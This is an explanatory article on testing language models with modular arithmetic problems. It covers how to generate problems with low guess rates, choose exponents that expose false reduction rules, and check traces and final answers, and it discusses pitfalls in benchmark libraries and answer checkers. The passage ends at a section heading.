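# Checking modular arithmetic in language models: verifying answers and inspecting reasoning

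## Modular arithmetic, written reasoning and two kinds of check

Modular arithmetic treats two whole numbers as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number, just as 15 and 3 are the same hour on a twelve-hour clock. Carl Friedrich Gauss gave the subject its modern form in 1801, and public-key cryptography and the check digits in book and bank account numbers now depend on it. Researchers also give language models modular arithmetic problems. A short conventional program can compute the correct answer and every intermediate value, so an examiner can compare the model's work with exact results.

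Take the remainder that 3¹⁰⁰ leaves on division by 7. The number has 48 digits, but there is no need to write it out. Multiply by 3 again and again, keeping only the remainder each time: 3¹ leaves 3, 3² = 9 leaves 2, 3³ leaves 6 (3 times the previous remainder), 3⁴ leaves 4 (from 18), 3⁵ leaves 5 (from 12) and 3⁶ leaves 1 (from 15). The next multiplication gives 3, and the sequence starts again. So the remainders repeat every six powers, and since 100 = 6·16 + 4,

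3¹⁰⁰ = (3⁶)¹⁶ · 3⁴ ≡ 1¹⁶ · 81 ≡ 4 (mod 7),

because 81 = 7·11 + 4. The answer is 4.

The modulus is the number one divides by, here 7. The residue is the remainder, a number from 0 to the modulus minus 1. Two numbers are congruent, written with the sign ≡, if the modulus divides their difference.

### The rules a checker needs

These definitions are nearly Gauss's own, which Siebeneicher (2012) quotes in English translation in *Residues*. Gauss used "residue" more broadly, for any number congruent to a given number, so −3, 4 and 11 are all residues of 81 modulo 7. He called the residue in today's narrower sense the "least positive residue".

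Gauss then proves that congruent numbers stay congruent under addition, subtraction, multiplication and raising to a power, so one can take remainders before or after any of these operations. To find 58·45 + 30 modulo 7, one can work out 2,640 and divide by 7, which leaves 1. Or one can first replace 58 by 2, 45 by 3 and 30 by 2, and get 2·3 + 2 = 8, which also leaves 1. Both calculations are correct but have few numbers in common, so anyone checking the working has to allow for either.

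Exponents follow a different rule. An exponent counts multiplications, so it reduces by the length of the cycle (6 for powers of 3 modulo 7), not by the modulus. Reducing the exponent of 3¹⁰⁰ by 7 gives 3² and the wrong answer 2. Gauss showed that for a prime modulus p and a base that p does not divide, the cycle length is p − 1 or a factor of it. Modulo 7 it must be 1, 2, 3 or 6, and the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 1 and then repeat. For a modulus that is not prime, Euler's theorem gives a safe number to reduce by if the base and modulus have no common factor. That number is the count of positive integers up to the modulus that have no common factor with it. If the base and modulus do share a factor, the cycle may never pass through 1. The last digits of the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 8, 6 and then repeat, so the cycle length is 4. Although 100 is a multiple of 4, 2¹⁰⁰ ends in 6, not in 2⁰ = 1.

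Dividing both sides of a congruence by the same number can make it false. For example, 6 ≡ 16 (mod 10) is true, but halving both sides gives 3 ≡ 8 (mod 10), which is false because 10 does not divide 5. A divisor can be safely cancelled only if it has no common factor with the modulus other than 1. Otherwise, the modulus must also be divided by the greatest common factor of the two, which here gives the true statement 3 ≡ 8 (mod 5). With a prime modulus such as 7, any divisor that is not a multiple of 7 can be cancelled. Dividing by 3 modulo 7, for instance, is the same as multiplying by 5, because 3·5 = 15 ≡ 1 (mod 7).

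### What a model writes, and how to check it

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word or number) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. Given 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7, a model may write "4" at once, or it may first write intermediate steps, such as 3⁶ ≡ 1 and 100 = 6·16 + 4, which become input for what it writes next. These steps are usually called a chain of thought, or a "trace" for short.

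According to Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, models write traces mainly because doing so improves their performance. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) credits earlier work on "scratchpads" with finding that a model needs to write out its intermediate work to carry out a computation of many steps. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, point out that long addition runs from right to left, while a model produces digits in the order in which they appear. A model that writes only the sum therefore has to settle the leading digit before writing down any carries. The problem is worse for remainders, because the whole answer may be one digit that depends on every digit of the problem.

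Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, measured how the length of a written chain of steps affects accuracy on a modular task. The problems are bracketed expressions modulo 11, solved by repeatedly replacing the leftmost part that is ready to evaluate with its residue. For example, (7 + 9)·3 − 5 becomes 5·3 − 5, then 4 − 5, then 10. They trained a small three-layer network to write only the first L steps of a twenty-step chain, for different values of L. Networks trained on short chains did badly on their own. Accuracy rose with L and jumped between 18 and 19 steps. At 19 and 20 steps, the network alone matched a much more elaborate setup in which it proposed 16 candidates for each step and an oracle (a program that knows the true values) picked a valid one. There is no reason to expect the jump at the same length in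 a commercial model, which is much larger and not trained for this one task. But the experiment does isolate chain length as the cause of the improvement.

None of this guarantees that a model used its written steps to reach its answer, even when both are correct. Finding out whether it did requires separate tests.

An answer check compares a response's final answer with a reference answer and ignores the reasoning before it. A trace check tests whether each step of the reasoning is true and follows from what came before. A verifier is whatever carries out the check, such as a short program, a second language model or a person. Verifiers can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance passes something wrong, and a false rejection fails something right.

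An answer can be right or wrong, and the steps behind it valid or invalid, which makes four cases. The table gives an invented trace of each case for 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7. The last column shows how often each case occurred in real traces from physics, not modular arithmetic. Yeadon and colleagues had three leading models write numbered solutions to 79 very hard exam questions, and labelled the 237 traces by hand and with the help of other models.

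| Answer | Steps | Example trace | Answer check | Trace check | Physics traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | 3⁶ ≡ 1; 100 = 6·16 + 4; 3⁴ = 81 ≡ 4. Answer: 4 | Accepts | Accepts | 130 |
| Right | Invalid | The powers of 3 repeat every 8; 100 = 8·12 + 4; 3⁴ = 81 ≡ 4. Answer: 4 | Accepts | Rejects | 24 |
| Wrong | Invalid | 100 ≡ 2 (mod 7), so 3¹⁰⁰ ≡ 3² ≡ 2. Answer: 2 | Rejects | Rejects | 83 |
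| Wrong | Valid | 3⁶ ≡ 1; 100 = 6·16 + 4; 3⁴ = 81 ≡ 4. Answer: 5 | Rejects | Accepts, unless it includes the answer line | 0 |

The trace in the second row relies on a false claim, since 3⁸ leaves remainder 2, not 1. It still reaches 4 because 96 happens to be a multiple of both 6 and 8. The same false rule gives the right answer for every exponent from 96 to 103, then fails at 104. Over all exponents it is right one time in three, which is better than guessing among the six possible residues. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes a similar error in pupils who work out (−8) − (−5) as "8 minus 5 is 3, it's negative so −3". Their answer is correct, but the same rule gives the wrong answer for (−5) − (−8).

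An answer check accepts every response of this sort, so it would have caught none of the 24 in the physics collection. How much that matters depends on the error, which undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24. The other errors were mostly slips that the model corrected, mistakes in side remarks, or numerical errors too small to change the conclusion.

The last row, a wrong answer with no false step, was empty in the physics collection. If the final answer itself counts as a claim, a wrong one is already a false step, so a trace can fall in this row only if the trace check stops before the last line. Something close to this happens when a model misreports the result of a correct calculation. Bie and colleagues gave long additions to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and some of its few errors came from copying the program's correct result wrongly into the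 answer.

### Why these problems make good test beds

The physics collection also shows how much work checking a trace can take. In the traces that both covered, the human and machine labellers agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 79.3% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. When both named the first false step, they named the same one only about half the time. Of 99 questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

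Modular arithmetic avoids most of this. In the programming language Python the expression pow(3, 100, 7) returns 4, and nobody has to argue about it. The intermediate values are just as easy to get, so a program can test a line such as "3⁴ ≡ 4" as readily as the final answer. The oracle that Gai and colleagues used does exactly this at every step. (It checks against one prescribed order of work, so it would turn down a correct step taken out of order, which a fair trace check should not do.)

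Modular arithmetic problems are also easy to generate. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 task generators, each with a program that verifies the answers. They argue that generated problems never run out, that their difficulty is adjustable and that a model cannot have memorised them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) also uses generated arithmetic, as a controlled setting for studying reasoning failures. With small moduli, however, memorisation may still be possible. There are infinitely many problems of the form aᵇ mod 7, but the result depends only on the remainders when a is divided by 7 and b by 6, so 42 cases cover them all. For example, 10¹⁰⁶ mod 7 reduces to the same case as 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7.

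A fixed modulus also keeps numbers small. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses synthetic word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school, with all arithmetic done modulo 23. A line in a solution may read 12 + 20 = 9. No value exceeds 22, so the model faces no hard sums, and the problems test whether it combines the right quantities in the right order. The set has over 90 trillion solution templates, and a program can verify every solution.

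An examiner can make a problem harder by lengthening the numbers, enlarging the modulus or adding steps. Adding steps is effective because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99 times in 100, and its errors are independent, it completes 95 steps without an error only about 38% of the time. Real models need not follow that formula, and *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* presents a 196-step run as evidence against being too pessimistic. Still, *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested a range of models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps and found that average accuracy was about 43% lower at 95 steps than at 5.

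### Where models stand

The strongest current models solve small cases almost every time. In 2025, Stojanovski and colleagues suggested that basic arithmetic "may be approaching saturation". Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) report in *When Tools Lie* that two Claude models with calculation tools and no added checking step answered every graded problem correctly when nobody tampered with the tools. Scores on problems like 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7 therefore no longer distinguish the leading models.

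This does not hold for small models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions of the form "(a + b) mod k", with a and b up to 200 and k up to 100. The model did poorly on most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. Oddly, it did better on questions about cyclic concepts that require the same addition but don't mention a modulus.

Leading models fail on harder variants, and the clearest evidence is from ordinary arithmetic. When Bie and colleagues asked 2025 models for the sum of two numbers and "just the answer", accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew towards 100 digits, for every model except the one that ran code. Newer models that are allowed to write out their work can handle much longer numbers. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested models on 220 problems, made up of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20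 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and in the same form as its right ones, so a reader without a reference answer would have had no sign that they were wrong.

Mohsenvand proves that if each step of a calculation reads only a small fixed window of the page, a finite test can establish that a network is correct for inputs of every length. His own small model passed on all 2,446 possible windows. If each step may also read the steps before it, as in chain of thought, no finite test is enough, because for any finite set of tests one can construct a network that passes them all and makes an error on a longer calculation. The proof shows that such failures are possible but gives no error rate for any actual model. Still, a perfect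 score on a sample of any size does not guarantee that the next answer is right, so anyone who needs it to be right has to check it.

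## Writing problems that a wrong method will fail

Whether an answer check catches a wrong method depends on the problem. For example, the false rule that the powers of 3 mod 7 repeat every 8 steps gives the right answer for 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7 but the wrong answer for 3¹⁰⁴ mod 7.

### Generating the set

The examiner first chooses a modulus, a size for the numbers and a number of operations. The modulus determines how many answers are possible. Larger numbers take more work to reduce. For example, 58·45 mod 7 can take two divisions before the multiplication, while 2·3 mod 7 takes none. Each added operation is another step the model has to get right.

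It is best to change one setting at a time. If a model does well with two-digit numbers modulo 7 and badly with five-digit numbers modulo 97, you can't tell whether the larger numbers or the larger modulus caused the drop. In *Investigating Symbolic Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Dave, Kifer and colleagues (2024) measured difficulty by input size on five tasks, including modular arithmetic. They tested eight models and found that performance fell as the inputs grew. Those models are long out of date, but the design is still good.

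A program then draws the problems at random, starting from a recorded number called the seed. The same program with the same seed produces the same problems, so other people can repeat the test, and a new seed gives a fresh set. If somebody edits the program, the same seed may no longer produce the same problems. *REASONING CORE* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), which presents 50 problem generators, therefore also records the exact problems used and a fingerprint of each generator's behaviour.

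For each problem, the program should store the true intermediate values as well as the answer. For 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7, these are the remainders in the cycle, the cycle length and the split of the exponent. Storing them takes almost no work at this point, and a trace check will need them later. Reasoning Gym, a library by Stojanovski and colleagues, keeps a record beside each question, though some tasks store more than others. For a question asking for the prime factors of 656, the record holds the number, its factors (2, 2, 2, 2 and 41) and the range it came from. The stored values should be treated as true facts, not as steps that the reasoning must follow in order, unless the problem prescribes its own order of work, like the modulo-11 expressions that Gai and colleagues used.

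Random draws repeat themselves sooner than one might expect. There are only 121 products of two residues modulo 11, and 100 random draws cover about 68 of them on average. Stojanovski and colleagues write that "no two generated instances are identical", but the standard settings of their factorisation task draw a number from 2 to 1,000. By the thousandth question, at the latest, one of them has to come up again. Repeats make a test look larger than it is, so the program should remove them, and it should compare problems after reduction. 10¹⁰⁶ mod 7 and 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7 then count as one problem. (An examiner who wants to know whether the model can reduce a base might reasonably keep both.)

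The last step is to hold out whole ranges of problems, which matters most if someone will train a model on problems from the same generator. Holding out a random tenth is weak protection, because most of those problems reduce to cases already in the training data. It is safer to hold out a whole modulus, all exponents above some limit, or all chains longer than some length.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, go further and hold out entire types of problem. They wrote 400 problem generators, set 50 aside at random and drew 50 problems from each for a fixed test of 2,500. One of the held-out generators is called CRT, presumably for the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders on division by several others. The training generators include CongruentEquation and DiscreteLogarithm, so a model may have practised closely related skills in training. An examiner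 holding out a skill has to check what the problems require, because task names are a poor guide.

### What a model scores without calculating

Some answers come up more often than others, and the guess rate is the score a model would get by always giving the most common one. For a sum of two random residues modulo 12, all twelve answers are equally common, so the guess rate is 1/12, or 8.3%.

Products give some answers more often than others. Modulo 11, a product is 0 only if one of the two residues is 0, which happens in 21 of the 121 possible pairs, or 17.4%. Modulo 12, the product is 0 for 40 of the 144 pairs, or 27.8%. Of these, 23 contain a 0 and the other 17 don't, such as 3·4, 2·6 and 8·9. With powers, one answer can be even more common. In 15 of the 42 cases that cover every problem of the form aᵇ mod 7, or 35.7%, the answer is 1.

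| Problem | Commonest answer | How often | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two residues mod 12 | All equal | 12 of 144 | 8.3% |
| Product of two residues mod 11 | 0 | 21 of 121 | 17.4% |
| Product of two residues mod 12 | 0 | 40 of 144 | 27.8% |
| The same, without 0 as a factor | 6 | 20 of 121 | 16.5% |
| aᵇ mod 7, all 42 cases | 1 | 15 of 42 | 35.7% |

The fourth row shows that banning zeros does not always solve the problem. It works with a prime modulus such as 11, where the ten remaining answers are equally common, but modulo 12 it only changes the most common answer from 0 to 6. It is better to draw the answer first, with every residue equally likely, and then draw a pair of factors that produces it. This lowers the guess rate for products modulo 12 to 8.3%. Sileo and colleagues include a similar rule in their checklist for generator developers. If one answer dominates, or if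 a baseline using only the wording or length of the question beats chance, the developer should rebalance the answers, remove the cue or drop the variant.

Suppose the examiner has already run an unbalanced test. The model scored p, and the guess rate is g. If the model really solves a share k of the problems and gives the commonest answer to all the others, then

p = k + (1 − k)·g, so k = (p − g)/(1 − g).

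A model that scores 40% on products modulo 12 has p = 0.40 and g = 0.278, which gives

k = (0.400 − 0.278)/(1 − 0.278) = 0.122/0.722 ≈ 0.169.

On this estimate it solves about 17% of the problems, and guessing accounts for the rest of its score.

The estimate depends on how the model answers when it fails. If it picks one of the twelve residues at random, it is right only 8.3% of the time, and the same formula gives k ≈ 35% instead of 17%. The estimate is also imprecise with only 100 problems. A score of 40% then has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and dividing by 0.722 widens that to about 13, so the 17% could easily be 4% or 30%.

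Scoring the problems whose answer is 0 separately reveals more from the same test. A model that always answers 0 gets all of these right and all the others wrong. A model that calculates should do reasonably well on both groups, though it may do better on the zeros, since anything times 0 is 0.

### Choosing exponents that expose a false rule

A false rule can be harder to spot than guessing, which leaves a pattern in the answers. The rule's answers vary from problem to problem, and some of them are right. A common false rule is to reduce an exponent by the modulus instead of by the length of the cycle. For powers of 3 modulo 7, that means reducing by 7 instead of 6. This gives the wrong answer for 3¹⁰⁰ but the right one for 3⁴⁶. Since 46 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by either 7 or 6, both rules give 3⁴ ≡ 4.

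The false rule gives the right answer for one exponent in six. Any exponent can be written as e = 7q + r, where r is the remainder from 0 to 6, and the false rule replaces 3ᵉ by 3ʳ. The two agree modulo 7 exactly when their exponents differ by a multiple of 6. The difference is 7q, and since 7 and 6 have no common factor, 7q is a multiple of 6 only if q is. So e must lie between 0 and 6, between 42 and 48, between 84 and 90, and so on, which is 7 of every 42 consecutive exponents.

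The exponents for which the false rule gives the right answer come in runs, and the first run includes every positive exponent below 7. These exponents need no reduction, so they cannot reveal a faulty reduction method. If an examiner draws exponents only from 1 to 10, the false rule is right for six of the ten.

The base matters as much. The one-in-six rate holds for 3 and 5, whose powers repeat every six steps. The powers of 2 and 4 repeat every three steps, so the false rule passes a third of the time. For 6, whose powers alternate between 6 and 1, it passes half the time, and for 1 it always passes. Averaged over the bases from 1 to 6, the pass rate is 5 in 12, or about 42%, so choosing the base at random makes a much weaker test than using only 3 and 5.

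If the examiner can name the likely mistakes in advance, they can choose problems on which those mistakes lead to wrong answers. The table shows four powers of 3 modulo 7 and the answers three wrong methods give. The method in the last column multiplies 3 by the exponent instead of raising 3 to that power.

| Exponent | Right answer | Reduce by 7 | Reduce by 8 | Multiply 3 by the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
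| 46 | 4 | 4 (right) | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 4 (right) | 6 |
| 104 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 65 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Exponent 65 is the best of the four. All three wrong methods fail on it, and each gives a different wrong answer, so the answer is also a clue to what went wrong. (It is only a clue, since a slip in a sound calculation can end in 2 as well.)

Cancelling a common factor without adjusting the modulus gives the right answer for 3x ≡ 6 (mod 10), where the only solution from 0 to 9 is 2. For 2x ≡ 6 (mod 10), it gives x ≡ 3 and misses x = 8, so asking for the number of solutions from 0 to 9 will expose the error. A problem that tests for misuse of Euler's theorem needs a base that shares a factor with the modulus, as in 2¹⁰⁰ mod 10.

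Several random problems are also needed because nobody can list every false rule. If the examiner draws each exponent independently from a long range, the rule that reduces exponents modulo 7 passes two problems with probability 1/36, three with probability 1/216 and five with probability 1/7,776. With random bases from 1 to 6, the probability of passing five problems rises to about 1 in 80. Neighbouring exponents are unsuitable because a model using this false rule will answer correctly for every exponent from 84 to 90.

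Requiring a perfect score can also fail a model that uses a valid method. If the model slips on one problem in twenty, it gets five out of five only 77% of the time. It is usually better to set more problems and look at the score. Out of 20, that model should get about 19, and one using the false rule should get about 3.

### Reasoning Gym and RLVE

Reasoning Gym and RLVE are mainly meant for training models, but an examiner can use them for testing too.

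Reasoning Gym has arithmetic tasks on long sums and products, greatest common divisors, powers and prime factors. Most of its modular arithmetic is indirect. The task calendar_arithmetic includes questions about which weekday falls a given number of days from another, which is a calculation modulo 7. The task modulo_grid shows a grid with a pattern that follows a remainder rule and some cells missing. The task on powers stops at an exponent of 8, and the settings that Stojanovski and colleagues list for their tests include nothing of the form aᵇ mod n. Anyone who wants to ask for 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7 has to write a separate generator.

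The library's tests used an easy and a hard version of each task, with difficulty settings specific to the task. The hard version of the products task is clearly harder, since it multiplies four to eight numbers of four to eight digits instead of two numbers of up to five digits. The hard version of the weekday task raises the maximum from 100 days to 200, which makes little difference to a calculation modulo 7. The hard version of modulo_grid has a larger grid and up to five missing cells instead of one, but its largest divisor falls from 20 to 7, so there are fewer rules to choose between. Some of the calendar questions also have a high guess rate. Only 97 years in every 400 are leap years, so answering "no" to a leap-year question about a random year is right 76% of the time.

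The scoring function receives the model's answer and the stored record for that problem, so a task can test whether an answer is valid instead of matching it against one string. This works better in some tasks than in others. Sileo and colleagues audited the library and confirmed serious faults in 13 of its 105 tasks. The scorer for one of them, on the Game of Life cellular automaton, gave full marks to any non-empty answer. Six more tasks, which the team counted separately, stored one valid answer and rejected other valid answers.

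The powers task prints negative bases without brackets, so a question can read −2², which is −4 by the usual convention. The stored answer is 4, the value of (−2)². Modulo 7, these are 3 and 4 respectively. A model that reads the question correctly would be marked wrong.

The team's method for finding faulty problems is worth copying. They gave a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, problems from the lowest difficulty levels, because a failure on a very easy problem is more likely to mean the problem is broken. They then passed each failed problem to a stronger model and then to a person. They note that they audited a rival collection after fixing their own, and that the audit was neither independent nor blinded.

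In SYNLOGIC, another rival collection, they found a program that evaluated stacked exponents from left to right. It would compute 2^(3²) as 8² = 64 instead of 2⁹ = 512. Both numbers leave remainder 1 when divided by 7, so a test modulo 7 would not reveal the error, but a test modulo 11 would, because the remainders are 9 and 6.

Stojanovski and colleagues tested models that have since been superseded. On the hard settings, averaged over all types of task, OpenAI's o3-mini led with 63.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 40.3%. Scores for "arithmetic" in this library are not always comparable. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got 89.7% before any extra training in an experiment that used a single held-out arithmetic task, but 29.6% in another that gave a figure for the category.

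Sileo and colleagues' 2026 figures come from their own collection, which mixes arithmetic with logic, planning and code. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with roughly 300 billion parameters, reached 90% on 18 of the 50 tasks when it could reason at length first. Without that reasoning, it averaged 61% on the same 18. The team limited outputs to 8,192 tokens, so some failures may be answers the model had no room to finish.

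RLVE has 400 environments, each a problem generator with its scorer. Besides the three already mentioned, those for modular arithmetic include SumMOD, SelfPowerSequenceMOD and CatalanNumberMod. Zeng and colleagues set difficulty with a single whole number, starting from 0. In the multiplication environment, for example, a higher level means longer numbers. They require that any model able to solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones. In modular arithmetic, longer chains of operations meet this requirement, but a larger modulus may not, since knowing the powers of 3 modulo 97 doesn't help in finding the powers of 3 modulo 7.

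During training, the difficulty level adapts to the model. Once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the current top level, the program calculates its accuracy. If that is 90% or more, the top level rises by one, and the program draws new problems from the four highest levels reached. An examiner could use the same procedure without training the model to find where it starts to fail. However, the level numbers are of little use for comparing environments. After 400 training steps, the top level ranged from 0 to 12 across environments.

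RLVE's scorers give scores between −1 and 1. An answer that the program cannot read gets −1, and many environments give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some give partial credit for being close. In one counting problem, the score is the smaller of the true and given numbers divided by the larger, raised to the tenth power. That makes sense for a count but would be a mistake for a remainder. If the true remainder modulo 1,000 is 500 and the model answers 490, the formula gives 0.82, but an error of one in the original calculation can move a remainder from 999 to 0, for which the formula gives 0.

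Some problems have more than one right answer. In a discrete logarithm problem, the model has to find an exponent, such as an x with 3ˣ ≡ 4 (mod 7), where 4, 10, 16 and 100 all work. A scorer can raise 3 to the model's answer and check that the remainder mod 7 is 4, or the question can ask for the smallest positive x. Zeng and colleagues use the first approach wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one. They average their results over many environments and don't report separate scores for the modular ones.

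### Why competitions ask for a remainder modulo 1,000

Zeng and colleagues also tested their models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students that AI developers often use as a benchmark. Each exam has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

Many good problems have answers far outside that range. For example, a set of 100 objects has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 31 digits. If the question asks for the remainder when that number is divided by 1,000, the answer becomes 376. A program can compare the model's answer with a stored 376, and doesn't have to handle the full number written in digits, in scientific notation or as 2¹⁰⁰. Using 1,000 also adds little work, because the remainder is just the last three digits.

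Different numbers can have the same last three digits, so a wrong method can still produce the expected answer. Mistakes are not random, so this can happen more often than the one time in a thousand expected from random wrong answers. Suppose a problem asks for the number of subsets of a 100-element set, modulo 1,000. The answer is 376, the remainder of 2¹⁰⁰. The powers of 2 modulo 1,000 repeat every 100 steps once the exponent reaches 3, so 2²⁰⁰ also leaves 376, and a solver who misreads the question and counts ordered pairs of subsets will pass. Similarly, the sum 1! + 2! + … + 100! leaves 313, but every factorial from 15! onwards ends in three zeros, so a solver who stops anywhere from 14! to 99! also gets 313.

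The format also changes what the problem tests. A solver can find the last three digits of 2¹⁰⁰ from the cycle without computing the full number, but someone who finds the right count and then reduces it incorrectly gets no credit. AIME problems with fractional answers often ask for m + n, where m/n is the answer in lowest terms. This has the same weakness, because 3/5 and 1/7 both give 8.

The AIME is also small and public. Its two papers a year have 30 questions in total, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per problem, which reduces the effect of chance in a single attempt but does not add problems. The published answers are still available to anyone collecting training data.

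## Checking the final answer

To check a model's answer to 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7, a program first has to find the answer in the model's text, which is often a page long and contains dozens of numbers. It then has to put the answer into a standard form, compare it with the reference answer, 4, and record the reason for any rejection. The program can make mistakes at any of these stages, and researchers have measured how often some widely used checkers do.

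### Finding the answer

Simple search rules work badly on modular arithmetic. A model may well end its response with "3¹⁰⁰ ≡ 4 (mod 7)". A program that takes the last number in the response reads 7, and since a remainder mod 7 is never 7, it rejects every response that ends this way. A program that takes the first number on the line reads 3. Searching for a 4 anywhere is worse, because it accepts a wrong response that mentions 3⁴ or 14.

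The usual remedy is to tell the model where to put its answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) told their models to write the final result inside `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame. Their checker reads the last box in the response, so a model that boxes an intermediate result and then boxes its final answer is graded on the final answer.

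The answer format a prompt requests has to be one the checker can read. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checker configurations on reference answers rewritten without changing their meaning. When the answers were put in a box, the default configuration of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library, accepted 75.1% of them. The same library accepted 8.0% when set to read plain expressions. A checker that compares cleaned-up text accepted none, and the fourth returned no verdict on any of them. Xin does not count these results as faults, because not every checker claims to handle boxed answers. But anyone who asks for boxed answers and uses the wrong checker will get a score near zero even from a good model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cites a finding that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a benchmark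 of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Some responses will have no boxed answer, because the model didn't follow the instruction or reached its token limit. The program can reject these responses or use a looser search to find the answer. Either is defensible if the program counts them separately, since omitting the box is a different problem from being unable to calculate.

### Putting it into a standard form

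Before comparing answers, the program should strip spaces, line breaks, dollar signs (which mark mathematics in LaTeX) and a final full stop. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of the failures Xin found, including 93.0% of the wrongful rejections by Math-Verify's default configuration in the categories it is meant to handle. That configuration accepted ½ written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

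Parsing integers can also cause errors. Python's `int()` function ignores a stray space or line break around a number, as in " 4", but it raises an error on "4." and on "−3" typed with a true minus sign instead of a hyphen. Deleting commas correctly turns "1,000" into 1000, but it also turns "3,8", the two solutions of 2x ≡ 6 (mod 10), into 38. It is safer to delete a comma only when exactly three digits follow it, and never in a problem that can have several solutions.

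### Comparing remainders

Which answers to 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7 are correct depends on what the question asks for. If it asks for the remainder, only 4 is correct. If it asks for any number congruent to 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7, −3 and 11 are also correct.

A checker that accepts any congruent number lets through answers that involve no modular arithmetic. For example, a model asked for 58·45 + 30 modulo 7 could pass by answering 2,640, the plain value of the expression. For a remainder question like this one, it is better to require a number from 0 to 6 and to record congruent numbers outside that range separately. The examiner then knows that the model calculated correctly but didn't finish, or used a different convention.

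If a question asks for a remainder and the model answers "x ≡ 4 (mod 7)", the answer means 4, provided that the question's modulus is also 7. For an equation such as 3x ≡ 5 (mod 7), "x ≡ 4 (mod 7)" is the complete answer, because it covers 4, 11, −3 and every other solution. "x ≡ 4 (mod 14)" would be wrong there, since it leaves out 11. Some equations have correct answers with different moduli. For 2x ≡ 6 (mod 10), "x ≡ 3 (mod 5)" and "x ≡ 3 or 8 (mod 10)" are both right. A program can check all these cases by listing the numbers that satisfy the model's answer and comparing them with the true solutions. The list has to run from 0 to one less than a common multiple of the question's modulus and the answer's modulus, because a shorter list can miss a difference. For "x ≡ 4 (mod 14)" that means 0 to 13, where the true solutions are 4 and 11 and the model's answer gives only 4.

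The reference answer can be wrong. In C, `-3 % 7` gives −3, because C rounds the quotient towards zero, so that −3 = 0·7 − 3. Python rounds the quotient down, so that −3 = (−1)·7 + 4, and the same expression gives 4. If an examiner generates problems of the form (a − b) mod 7 from two random residues and computes the references in C, about 43% of the references will be negative, because a is smaller than b in 21 of the 49 possible pairs. The checker will then reject every correct remainder on those problems. Adding the modulus to any negative result fixes this. Large numbers can also cause errors. JavaScript's ordinary numbers cannot hold 3³⁴ or any higher power of 3 exactly, so a program that computes the power before taking the remainder works from a rounded value.

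Once both sides are integers, the program should test only whether they are equal. Many general checkers also allow a small numerical tolerance, which is sensible for decimals. One of Xin's four configurations compares the text, then the numerical values within one part in 10,000, then the algebraic forms. Xin gave it answers that were wrong by exactly one. It rejected all 1,081 of them where the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% reflects only how many large references were in the sample. With a modulus of 1,000,003 and a reference of 500,000, the same tolerance would accept 100 wrong remainders. Tests that use only moduli up to 10,000 would not reveal the fault.

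The simplest way to check the final answer is to end each question with an instruction such as "Give the remainder as one whole number from 0 to 6, inside \boxed{}" and compare integers exactly. This avoids most of the difficulties of checking general mathematics answers, because there is only one correct way to write the remainder.

### Recording the reason

A bare "incorrect" hides too much. The program should distinguish at least these outcomes:

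- no answer found, or the response was cut off
- an answer that the program could not read
- more than one answer
- a congruent number outside the allowed range
- a readable answer that is wrong
- a crash or timeout in the checker

A checker can also fail to return a verdict, which is easy to forget. Xin's tolerance-based configuration returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten answers. All of those verdicts were correct, and it failed to run on the rest. The text-comparing checker judged every input but wrongly rejected 4.8%. Crashes and wrong rejections need different fixes. Crashes can also make a checker look better than it is. If a checker crashes on every wrong answer of some kind, it never accepts one, so a count that doesn't separate crashes from rejections gives it a false acceptance rate of zero on those answers.

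### How often checkers are wrong

Existing checkers are broadly either rule-based, comparing answers by fixed rules as above, or model-based, asking a language model whether two answers mean the same thing. The measurements below come from general and competition mathematics. None of the studies reports results for modular problems separately, but a one-integer answer should be much easier to check.

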